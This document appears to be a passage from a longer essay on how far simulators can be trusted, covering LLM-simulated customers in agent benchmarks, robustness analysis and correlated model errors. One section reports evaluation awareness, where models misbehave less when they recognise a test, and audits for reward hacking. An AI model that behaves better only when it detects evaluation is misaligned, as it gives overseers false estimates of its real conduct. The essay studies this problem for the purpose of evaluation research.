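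An evaluator deciding whether to approve a policy has to weigh the risk of rejecting a good one against the risk of approving a bad one. Rejecting a good banana-sorting policy wastes some work, and approving a bad one damages a few bananas. Approving a bad driving policy can kill someone, so a simulator whose errors are mostly optimistic may be unacceptable even if its average gap from reality is small. A simulator used for training should be judged by how much the policy improves outside the model, compared with how much it would have improved if the same money had been spent on real trials.

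A simulator's regret also has to be compared with the regret of a simple selection rule. In the example of policies A to E, the simulator's regret is zero, while choosing at random would give an average regret of 20 points. When the candidates are snapshots of one policy, always choosing the latest may give almost no regret, so a simulator that does equally well adds little.

Measuring regret requires real trials of every option, including those that would be rejected based on the simulator's results, but developers build simulators to avoid such trials. They can partly solve this problem by using policies they have already tested, as WMBench does, but a new policy may behave differently. Regret also depends heavily on the options. If all the candidates are equally good, any simulator has zero regret, and with only two candidates, a coin toss picks the better one half the time. One good decision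 therefore proves little, so evaluators need many, preferably between policies that are hard to tell apart. The mean gap and the correlation within each task remain useful because they draw on every policy, not only the winner.

The decision also has to specify what counts as success and when to check for it. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a real home, using hand-built rather than learned simulators, though the same question arises for any simulator. Their simulator passed all 240 trials in which a program switched a smart light on or off. A camera in the room showed that in 42 of them (17.5%), the light had not yet changed when the program was supposed to check it. All 42 were commands to switch off, with checks a quarter of a second or less after the command. Once the lights had settled, none of the 240 trials failed. The simulator's pass was good enough for someone who wants the lights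 off at night, but not for a program that takes its next step a tenth of a second later and assumes the light is already off.

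## Simulated users in AI evaluation

Zhan and colleagues could check their smart-home simulator with a camera, because a light is either on or off. An AI agent that serves customers is harder to check, since its success depends partly on how people reply to it. Developers therefore mostly test such agents with users simulated by other language models.

### One task from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is one of the best-known tests of this kind, set in an online shop and an airline. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) later repeated part of it with real people and published several of the tasks. In one of them, a customer in Philadelphia wants to swap the desk lamp they ordered for the cheapest one available, with any price difference going to a gift card. They also want to know how much money they will get back.

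Only the model that plays the customer sees these instructions. The agent gets the company's policy and tools for looking up and changing database records. The customer first gives an email address. The agent then finds the account and the order, looks up the lamps, proposes the cheapest one, and changes the order once the customer agrees.

After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one final state that the benchmark's designers marked as correct. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer asked for, in this case the refund amount. The agent must pass both checks, so it fails if it orders the second-cheapest lamp or never mentions the amount, even if the conversation was pleasant.

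Yao and colleagues also measured pass^k, which is how often an agent passes the same task in all *k* attempts. Leading agents of 2024, such as GPT-4o, passed fewer than half the tasks, and their pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. Some of that inconsistency may come from the simulated customer, which words the request differently each time.

*MUA-RL* (2025) explains that in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, some simulated customers have their own tools, to imitate situations such as technical support. In these cases, the simulator has to get the customer's actions right as well as the words.

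### Three ways to resemble real users

Simulated users can match real users in three ways: each can sound like a real person, a set of them can show the same spread of behaviour as a real population, and an agent can get the same score with them as with real users. An evaluator needs the third kind of match. *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (Zhang and Balog, 2020) already required a simulator to predict an agent's performance with real users, as well as to respond as a real user would.

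These can diverge. Suppose 60% of a shop's customers have their order number ready and 40% do not, and the shop is choosing between two agents.

| | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with the number (60%) | 90% | 80% |
| Customers without it (40%) | 40% | 70% |
| All real customers | 70% | 76% |
| Simulated customers, who always have it | 90% | 80% |

Each simulated conversation could match word for word what a real customer with an order number would write, so that no judge could tell it from a real one. The simulator would still overestimate agent A's score by 20 points and rank the wrong agent first.

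Getting the mix right may not be enough either. If 40% of the simulated customers lack the number but search their email for it when real customers would give up, agent A's score will still be too high. A simulator that writes in obviously artificial sentences could still give the right score if it has the right mix and gives up when real customers would. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024) therefore treats resembling users and predicting an agent's performance as separate objectives, and ranks simulators on the second by how far their predicted score is from the real one.

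### Eighteen tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether scores on τ-bench carry over to real users. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that switched the customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between two tests would see a gain of almost 9 points without having improved its agent.

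For the comparison with people, the team ran each task five times with GPT-4o on both sides and chose 18 tasks, three for each possible success rate from 0% to 100%. By construction, then, the average with simulated customers was 50%. The team recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in each of nine groups (except for one with 22). Each person played the customer in four tasks. To measure how far the simulated results were from the human ones, the team adapted a statistic called expected calibration error:

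ECE = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the agent's success rates with humans and with simulated users at difficulty level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
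| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated average of 50% is almost exactly right, but only because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, it is more than 10 points too high. The gap between the two groups is statistically significant and widens with age, to 19 points among people over 55, although that comparison includes the smallest group, with 22 people. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. Success rates in the three other countries did not differ significantly from those of young Americans. Small differences in the last column mean little, because with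 40 people per group, or about 27 conversations per level, even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly 7 points by chance.

With American participants as a whole, the agent succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and on 39.0% of the tasks where its success rate with simulated customers had been 60%. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that evaluations with simulated users underestimate agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately hard ones.

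Part of the first error probably comes from how the team chose the tasks. If an agent's true success rate with simulated customers is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing five runs in a row, and the task then counts as a 0% task. New simulated runs would have given a higher rate, so some underestimation would appear even with perfect simulated customers. This is the problem of selected data again, and five new runs per task, not used to choose the tasks, would have avoided it. Such luck explains much less of the 21-point error on the 60% tasks, which are near the middle of the scale, but that result depends on only three tasks.

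Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for human customers. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, where the customer was usually at fault. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might overlook how it handles confused or incomplete requests.

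### A score for simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 US residents, who were recruited in three separate batches so that three people attempted each of the 165 tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

Their User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100:

USI = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

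The four *D* scores cover communication style, how the user gives out information, how the user seeks clarification, and reactions to errors. *Eval* measures how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the agent match people's answers. Each *D* score averages several comparisons of the form

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

where *M* is the simulator's average and *H* the human one. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives 48. Since the formula compares averages, a simulator whose customers were all equally polite could score 100 even if real customers ranged from curt to effusive.

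| User | Communication style | ECE, in points | USI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another batch of people | 87.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B, trained to imitate users | 30.8 | 14.0 | 62.0 |
| HumanLM-opinion, trained to imitate users | 30.1 | 19.2 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31. GPT-4o's writing is very unlike a person's, but its calibration error is close to that of the human batches. An evaluator who cares only about the agent's score should therefore look at calibration error first. Zhou and colleagues advise reporting behaviour, task outcomes and survey ratings separately alongside the index, because a simulator can resemble people on one of these measures and differ on another.

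The agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people, up to 77.8% of the time compared with 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to an "easy mode" in which simulated customers volunteer everything and rarely object. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed fragments such as a name and a postcode, was unsure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. The explanation is plausible, but isolating it would require changing one habit at a time, which the study doesn't do.

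The same study compared τ-bench's automatic check with the customers' verdicts. Customers reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. They judged 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes, so they reported success about equally often in both groups. Some disagreement is understandable, since the check accepts only one final state and gives most correct refusals the same mark as a completed task.

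But customers can also be wrong. They may leave satisfied after the agent has cancelled the wrong booking, because they can't see the database. The program's check is therefore better evidence about the records, though customers' ratings are better evidence about the service. A language model is a poor substitute for customers in rating the service. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only three steps, though it was slightly stricter than they were about whether the task had succeeded.

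### Too easy or too hard?

Both studies found that agents did worse with Americans than with typical simulated customers, by about 5 points in the first and up to 14 in the second. Their results differ on the hardest tasks, where Seshadri and colleagues found the simulated scores too low. Besides the selection effect, the studies differ in their agents, tasks and definitions of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also averaged results over all their simulators, which makes their findings less subject to chance.

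Simulated customers can also be harder for an agent than real ones. The agent did worse with the four models trained to imitate people than with real people, probably because those models are bad at following a complicated role. Subtracting a fixed number of points therefore won't correct a simulated score. Any correction has to be based on real conversations of the kind being simulated.

Even the human results are not quite ground truth, because the participants were playing a role. A participant can misread instructions about details a real customer would know, such as which lamp is on the desk, and this could make the agent's success rate with people too low. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which the participant had played the part badly. This may have raised the rate by removing confused people of the sort who do contact customer service. Nobody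 has measured which effect is larger.

### A deliberately bad assistant

The simplest way to fix a simulated user is to improve its prompt. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty twice as often as people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Most other fixes start from records of real users.

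*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google, 2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. About a fifth of the tasks were randomly assigned to a bad assistant that misread keywords, focused on trivial details and had a degraded search function. Because the assignment was random, any difference in the shoppers' behaviour was caused by the assistant, unlike in the driving log. As expected, people reported more frustration with the bad assistant.

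The team then built three simulated shoppers from Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, the second also received three similar real conversations as examples at every turn, and the third was fine-tuned on the real conversations. In the key test, the second and third shoppers had access only to conversations with the good assistant but had to deal with the bad one. Both showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. *ConvApparel*, Google's own summary of the work (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), reports that the shopper with only instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient.

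This is a good test because a simulator that only repeated the habits of contented shoppers would fail it. But it covers only one kind of bad assistant, and it relies on a language model to judge how frustrated the simulated shoppers were. That model's ratings of real conversations correlated at only 0.17 with the shoppers' own reports. Ratings by human outsiders correlated at 0.12 with those reports and agreed far more with the model's ratings. So the simulators reproduced the frustration that an observer can see, which may differ from what a shopper feels.

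In a different test, a classifier trained on real and simulated conversations distinguished all three shoppers' conversations from real ones with 99% accuracy, and even one that used only single words and word pairs reached 92%. But a classifier trained only on the first shopper's conversations classified 96% of the fine-tuned shopper's as human. Fooling a classifier is therefore weak evidence of realism unless the classifier was trained on that kind of simulator.

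### Profiles taken from real chats

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce paper, builds simulated users from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. GPT-4o read each user's messages and wrote a profile of up to 15 instructions, such as omitting final punctuation, with examples from those messages. This produced 7,275 profiles. The team then had simulated users pursue the goals of 600 real conversations, with and without the profiles, and had GPT-4o judge whether each simulated user matched the real one on five dimensions.

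With a profile, the average match rate across five dimensions rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. One of the five, technical knowledge, matched 93% of the time with or without a profile. The average for the other four rose from about 7% to 33%. The study doesn't report how often two real conversations by the same person match, so it is hard to know how far 33% is from the best possible result.

The test data were also only partly held out. The team removed examples that came from the conversation under test but kept the commands, which GPT-4o had written after reading that conversation. Only 70 of the 600 cases used a profile built entirely from other conversations. A separate result for those 70 would show how much the commands revealed about the test conversations.

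The team next gave randomly chosen profiles to simulated customers on τ-bench. Averaged over six models, the agent's success rate fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. Changes for individual models ranged from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 15.5. Zhu and colleagues call this a realistic stress test, but they had no success rate with human customers for comparison, so it is unclear whether the lower average scores are more accurate.

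Some of the failures look artificial. In one airline task, the customer wanted to cancel two reservations without affecting other passengers. Because of its terse profile, the simulated customer said only to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. A real person who writes tersely would still have a reason to mention which flights to keep. In another task, the customer's instructions were to insist on a refund five times and never cancel, but the customer with a hesitant profile agreed to cancel at once.

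The study is more convincing about the hand-written moods in many of the original tasks. When told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions such as sobbing between asterisks, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was upset. When the team removed such instructions, the average success rate on shop tasks rose from 61.4% to 68.4%. Part of the original benchmark's difficulty therefore depends on how dramatically the model simulating the user expresses these moods.

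### Comparing whole populations

A profile can improve each simulated person without producing the right mix of people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes comparing sets of conversations instead of single ones, on eight dimensions that include length, emotion and errors. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) did this for 24 simulators, using 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing.

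For every real and simulated conversation, a language model described how the user behaved, for example how the user made requests and gave feedback. The team converted the descriptions into vectors and sorted them into 500 clusters. If *P*(*c*) is the share of real users in cluster *c* and *Q*(*c*) the share of simulated ones, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) · ln(P(c) / Q(c))

is large when simulated users lack behaviours that real users have. A cluster with 30% of the real users and 5% of the simulated ones adds 0.3 × ln 6, or 0.54. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives a measure of invented behaviour. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines the two directions and is zero when the populations are identical.

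| Users compared with the real ones | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Half Gemini 3.1 Pro, half GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |

On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to reproduce terse, businesslike users and generated users full of greetings and thanks, with no real counterpart. Mixing two simulators that behaved differently helped slightly, but mixing two similar ones could worsen the results. Most of the simulators closely resembled one another.

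Some of the gap may come from a difference in the assistants. The real users in WildChat talked to older OpenAI models, while the simulated users talked to a newer model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Real people might also have behaved differently with that model. The comparison between two sets of real users doesn't correct for this, because both sets come from WildChat.

HumanLM-opinion is among the closest to real users on coding here, but it had by far the lowest index of the five users in the table from Zhou and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the model can improvise when it imitates someone who wants help with code, but has to stick to a detailed script when it plays a τ-bench customer.

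None of these repairs has yet been shown to give an agent the score that real users would. The closest evidence is about training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing model beat the original in 51% of comparisons, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat beat the original in 58%. The fine-tuned simulator's realism clearly improved training here, but a simulator that works well for training could still give misleading scores.

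### Why use simulated users at all?

Testing with people is slow. A team comparing ten agents on τ-bench's 165 tasks, with three people per task for each agent, would need 4,950 conversations. Seshadri and colleagues allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so the conversations would take nearly 800 hours of participants' time, and the team would have to repeat them after changing the agents. Despite their findings, Zhou and colleagues recommend simulators for fast and broad comparisons, followed by tests with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. They add that agreement among several simulators can raise confidence but can't replace testing with people.

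Simulated users can also make the same request repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts, which is necessary for measuring pass^8, the chance that an agent succeeds in all eight attempts at a task. A developer who finds a bug can rerun the conversation that caused it.

Simulated users are perhaps most useful for testing rare or risky situations. A shop may wait months for a customer who tries to trick the agent into a false refund, and nobody should test an unfinished agent on a person in crisis. Zhang, Ling and colleagues, in *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, generate simulated sellers with seven adjustable personality traits and ten adversarial types, aimed at five kinds of agent failure. Such a test doesn't need a realistic share of fraudsters. If the agent pays out after a message that a real person could have written, the developer has found a real weakness. A test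 in which the agent never pays out is less informative, because real fraudsters may try something else.

### When the system recognises the test

A model of cortex computes the same voltages whether or not anyone is testing it. A language model may behave differently if something in the conversation suggests a test, which AI researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *d* in real use and *t* when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share *q* of the tests. The measured rate is then

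q · t + (1 − q) · d

If *d* is 5%, *t* is 1% and *q* is 60%, the evaluators measure 2.6%, about half the real rate. Running more conversations of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problem is particularly serious for automated audits. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, one language model acts as an auditor. It works from a short description of a scenario, plays the user, makes up the results of the target model's tools and can go back to try another approach. Another model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. The auditor has to simulate a whole workplace, and any implausible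 detail may reveal the test.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures against evaluation awareness, including a classifier that flags unrealistic moves by the auditor. Anthropic later handed the tool to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*, the newest version can audit a model with its actual system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its usual surrounding software.

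Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme measured how much more realistic audits become when the auditor is given real system prompts, tool definitions and code. They showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and counted how often it found the audit more realistic. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. In audits for reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating on the task), the real materials raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly.

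By the formula above, that could mean that the target cheats equally often whether or not it recognises a test. It could also mean that the target still recognised most of the tests, since a judge's assessment of a transcript doesn't measure what the target noticed. The judges are also biased towards whichever transcript they see second.

Better wording alone seems to do little to make audits more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, from the same programme, describes a generator whose single messages were harder to distinguish from real ones. Complete audits that used it were as easy to recognise as before, because the scenarios were harmful and the conversations developed unnaturally. Auditors can't remove the harmful scenario when it is what they want to test.

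Another approach starts from real conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method called Deployment Simulation. It takes recent conversations with an older model, deletes the older model's reply, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often the replacements contain undesired behaviour to forecast the rate in real use. After release, the company can compare the forecast with the actual rate, which gives it the ground truth that most simulations lack. In a study of GPT-5.4, the forecasts correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 92% of the categories where its rate changed by at least half, compared with 54% for a baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts.

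The method avoids the problem of the shop that can't replay its archive only by stopping after one reply, so it measures the new model's next reply but not where the conversation would have gone. It is also inefficient for rare events. A developer would have to replay about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's full paper, therefore keeps traditional stress tests for such cases.

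Outside researchers also can't see a company's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public data such as WildChat could substitute for them. Such data have their own population problem. Zhu and colleagues estimate that 72% of the WildChat users they profiled were under 35. Those users were also talking to models that companies have since replaced.

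## When several simulations agree

When there are no real outcomes to compare with, an evaluator can run the same test in several simulators and check whether they agree, although they can agree and all be wrong. Of 100 dashcam scenes that really ended in a crash, the driving model Vista showed no crash in 91 and GEM showed none in 88, so both were wrong on at least 79 of the same scenes. Both models were trained mostly on safe driving, so the second model's result added little to the first's.

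### Levins's argument and its critics

Philosophers of science call this method robustness analysis, and its best-known defence comes from population biology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, pointed out that every ecological model contains simplifications, so a result may come from one of them and not from the biology. He recommended studying each problem with several models that simplify different things, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

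1. Several models give the same result.
2. They share a core of assumptions, and each adds simplifications of its own.
3. If the result came from one of the simplifications, the models without it would probably not give that result.
4. So the result probably follows from the core.
5. The core is true of the real system.
6. So the result is probably true of the real system.

One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. His first model had two distinct habitats and his second a continuous range of them. Both ignored genetics, so he added a third model with one gene in two variants, and all three supported the claim. By contrast, the standard equation for population growth implies that species which multiply faster have smaller populations on average, because their numbers also crash faster when food runs short.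 If predators remove a fixed share of the population, this result can reverse. Levins concluded that biologists could not assert the result as a fact.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models is not data. They argued that if modellers know at least one of their models is true, whatever all the models imply must be true. But if modellers know that every model is false, or do not know whether any is true, the models' agreement is no evidence for what they imply. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, adds that modellers look for agreement because all their models are idealised, so on this argument it would never help them.

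In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) answered that most models are partly true and partly false. Comparing them shows what the true part implies, but the true part still needs support from observation. So agreement among models can justify the fourth step above, but not the fifth.

Weisberg's own defence uses models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the average number of predators per prey animal is

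rb / m

where *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* the death rate of the predators and *b* the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so the prey become more common relative to their predators. This still happens when Weisberg limits the prey's food supply or the predators' appetite, although other features of the simple model, such as its endless regular cycles, disappear. The robust result is a conditional statement: if a real system has the structure that these models share, then, other things being equal, a pesticide will favour the prey. Weisberg agrees that robustness analysis does not confirm this statement. Its support comes from the long record of such equations in describing real populations.

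The argument is harder to apply to learned simulators, because the assumptions that two video world models share are difficult to identify. Their record of success also comes mostly from ordinary scenes.

### Agreement that rules something out

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues instead that agreement counts when each new result rules out an explanation that the earlier ones left open. His example is the botanist Robert Brown, who saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827. The cause might have been the unusual shape of that plant's pollen, so Brown tried other plants. It might have been a vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals. The particles moved in every test, which ruled out both explanations.

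These experiments were far from independent, since they were nearly identical and a fault in one, such as a current in the water, would probably have affected the others. Schupbach concludes that a new test needs to differ from the old ones only in the respect relevant to a rival explanation, so that the favoured hypothesis predicts the same result again and the rival predicts a different one.

Vista and GEM may show no crash only because their training data contained few crashes. If a third model trained on safe driving also showed none, that would not rule out this explanation, however different the model's design. The same result from the model trained on accident videos could have ruled it out, but that model showed most of the crashes.

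Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account has limits when the agreement is among models. One difference is that Brown's minerals were real, so nature determined whether they moved, whereas a model that drops one false assumption still contains its others. Aki Lehtinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, concludes that robustness can strengthen the indirect support that data give to a result, but does not make the result highly probable.

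### How much ten simulators are worth

Averaging several simulators reduces their error only as far as their mistakes differ. If *n* simulators have errors of the same size, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, then the average is as accurate as that of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent simulators. Ten simulators with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6. If each one's estimate of a robot's success rate is typically off by 10 points, the average of ten independent simulators would be off by about 3 points, but the average of these ten is off by 8. Adding more hardly helps. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.7 here.

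Repeated runs of one model provide even less evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one language model provided as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings, depending on the model.

The formula also doesn't account for errors that are the same in every case. If ten world models all overrate every policy by 15 points, and their remaining errors are unrelated, the correlation is zero and the effective number is ten, but their average is still about 15 points too high.

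Correlated errors matter less when the aim is to rule out one explanation. Two brain models that differ in a single assumption will make almost the same errors, so averaging them is pointless, but comparing them shows whether a result depends on that assumption.

### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists often treat agreement among models as a reason for confidence. Schupbach cites a survey that found 118 articles doing so in six leading journals. But modelling centres have long copied and adapted one another's code. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) traced this ancestry and found 12 main families. According to Eos, the family tree covers 167 models, including 114 from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which runs models from many centres on the same tasks. The largest families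 can dominate a simple average. In one of these, CCM, Kuma and colleagues counted 3 model versions in CMIP's third phase and 32 in its sixth.

Related models often give similar results. Suppose that eight models from one family predict 5°C of warming, and two models unrelated to that family or to each other predict 3°C. The average of all ten is 4.6°C, but if each of the three families counts equally, it is 3.7°C. Models in CMIP's fifth and sixth phases differed in how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Weighting the models by family or shared code partly removed this difference, so part of it reflected which families had contributed more models.

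Weighting corrects for counting the same code many times, but not for mistakes that all 12 families make. It can also give too little weight to a family that is large because other centres judged its code the best.

### Brain models built from the same data

Brain models can share data as well as code. If several teams simulate a fly brain from the same connectome, a synapse that the mapping software missed will be missing from every model. Suppose 60% of the variance in each model's error comes from mistakes in the map and the rest from each team's own choices. The correlation between the models' errors is then 0.6, and averaging the models, however many there are, reduces only the error from the teams' choices. Building the same model from a second fly's connectome would test whether a result depends on one animal or one set of mapping mistakes better than comparing models built from the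 same connectome.

The two Blue Brain models have a similar problem. The later one was tuned to the synapse recordings behind the earlier one, so if both give the same strength for a connection, the agreement largely reflects those recordings. The fly model with a nerve cord took its neuron parameters from the 2024 brain model, so agreement between the two is not evidence for those parameters. Changing a shared assumption reveals more. For example, it showed that the 2024 team's prediction about Ir94e neurons depended on glutamate being inhibitory. Agreement on that prediction would not make the assumption more likely to be true, however many models shared it.

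### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models' errors are not always independent, even when the models come from competing companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models also tended to share errors even when their makers and designs differed.

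In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how correlated errors affect a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items in each of four datasets. In three of the datasets, 100 people had labelled every item, and their majority label counted as the right answer. The first of these, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The last column of the table shows how accurate the majority would have been if judges with the same error rates had erred independently.

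| Dataset | Effective judges | Majority of nine | Best single judge | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time, but identifying that judge requires knowing the right answers. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike. Choosing one judge per family did not help either.

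*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern with 15 models. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These tests used models as judges and exam candidates, so the results may not hold for simulated customers. But most of the simulators compared with WildChat users closely resembled one another, and simulators are often too polite. If an agent does well with five polite simulators, its success may still depend on their politeness.

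### Measuring independence or arguing for it

Where some real outcomes exist, a developer can run every simulator on those cases, subtract the real outcomes from the results, and correlate the errors between simulators. Recording each simulator's average error is also important. The comparison needs many cases, because with eight policies, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.9.

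Chance in the real outcomes can make simulators look more alike than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that three language models' errors correlated at 0.77 across 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. On toss-up questions, two forecasters with unrelated misjudgements of about 10 points would have errors that correlate at 0.96, because both errors include the same random outcomes. The same problem affects robot tests. If each policy has only 20 real trials and succeeds about half the time, luck shifts the measured success rate by about 11 points. If two simulators had unrelated errors of 5 points, their measured errors would then correlate at 0.83.

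The result also depends on what counts as independent. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. However, they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, which are probably similar, the correlation among them disappeared too, because any question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. A fault shared by similar simulators can go unnoticed in the same way.

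Kohli avoided this by measuring difficulty from how much the human labellers disagreed. On MNLI, sorting the items into three levels of difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall. Coinciding errors are also equally harmful to someone who relies on a panel's verdict, whether they come from hard questions or shared training.

Independence on one task may not carry over to another. Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair on MNLI, at 0.60. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers 62 tasks, models with the same names correlated at only 0.12 (with so few tasks, anything from about −0.13 to 0.36 is plausible). *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore warns against measuring diversity by counting companies or model families, and recommends checking any measure against the failures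 that matter.

Without real outcomes, developers can't calculate the simulators' errors, so they have to argue that the simulators are independent. They can trace shared code, training data and founding measurements, as Kuma and colleagues did for climate models. They should then list the ways all the simulators could be wrong together, and find or build a simulator that lacks each suspected cause. For polite simulated customers, this could be a model fine-tuned on real conversations or a simple script that answers curtly. The argument can still miss a shared fault that nobody has thought of.

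### What disagreement shows

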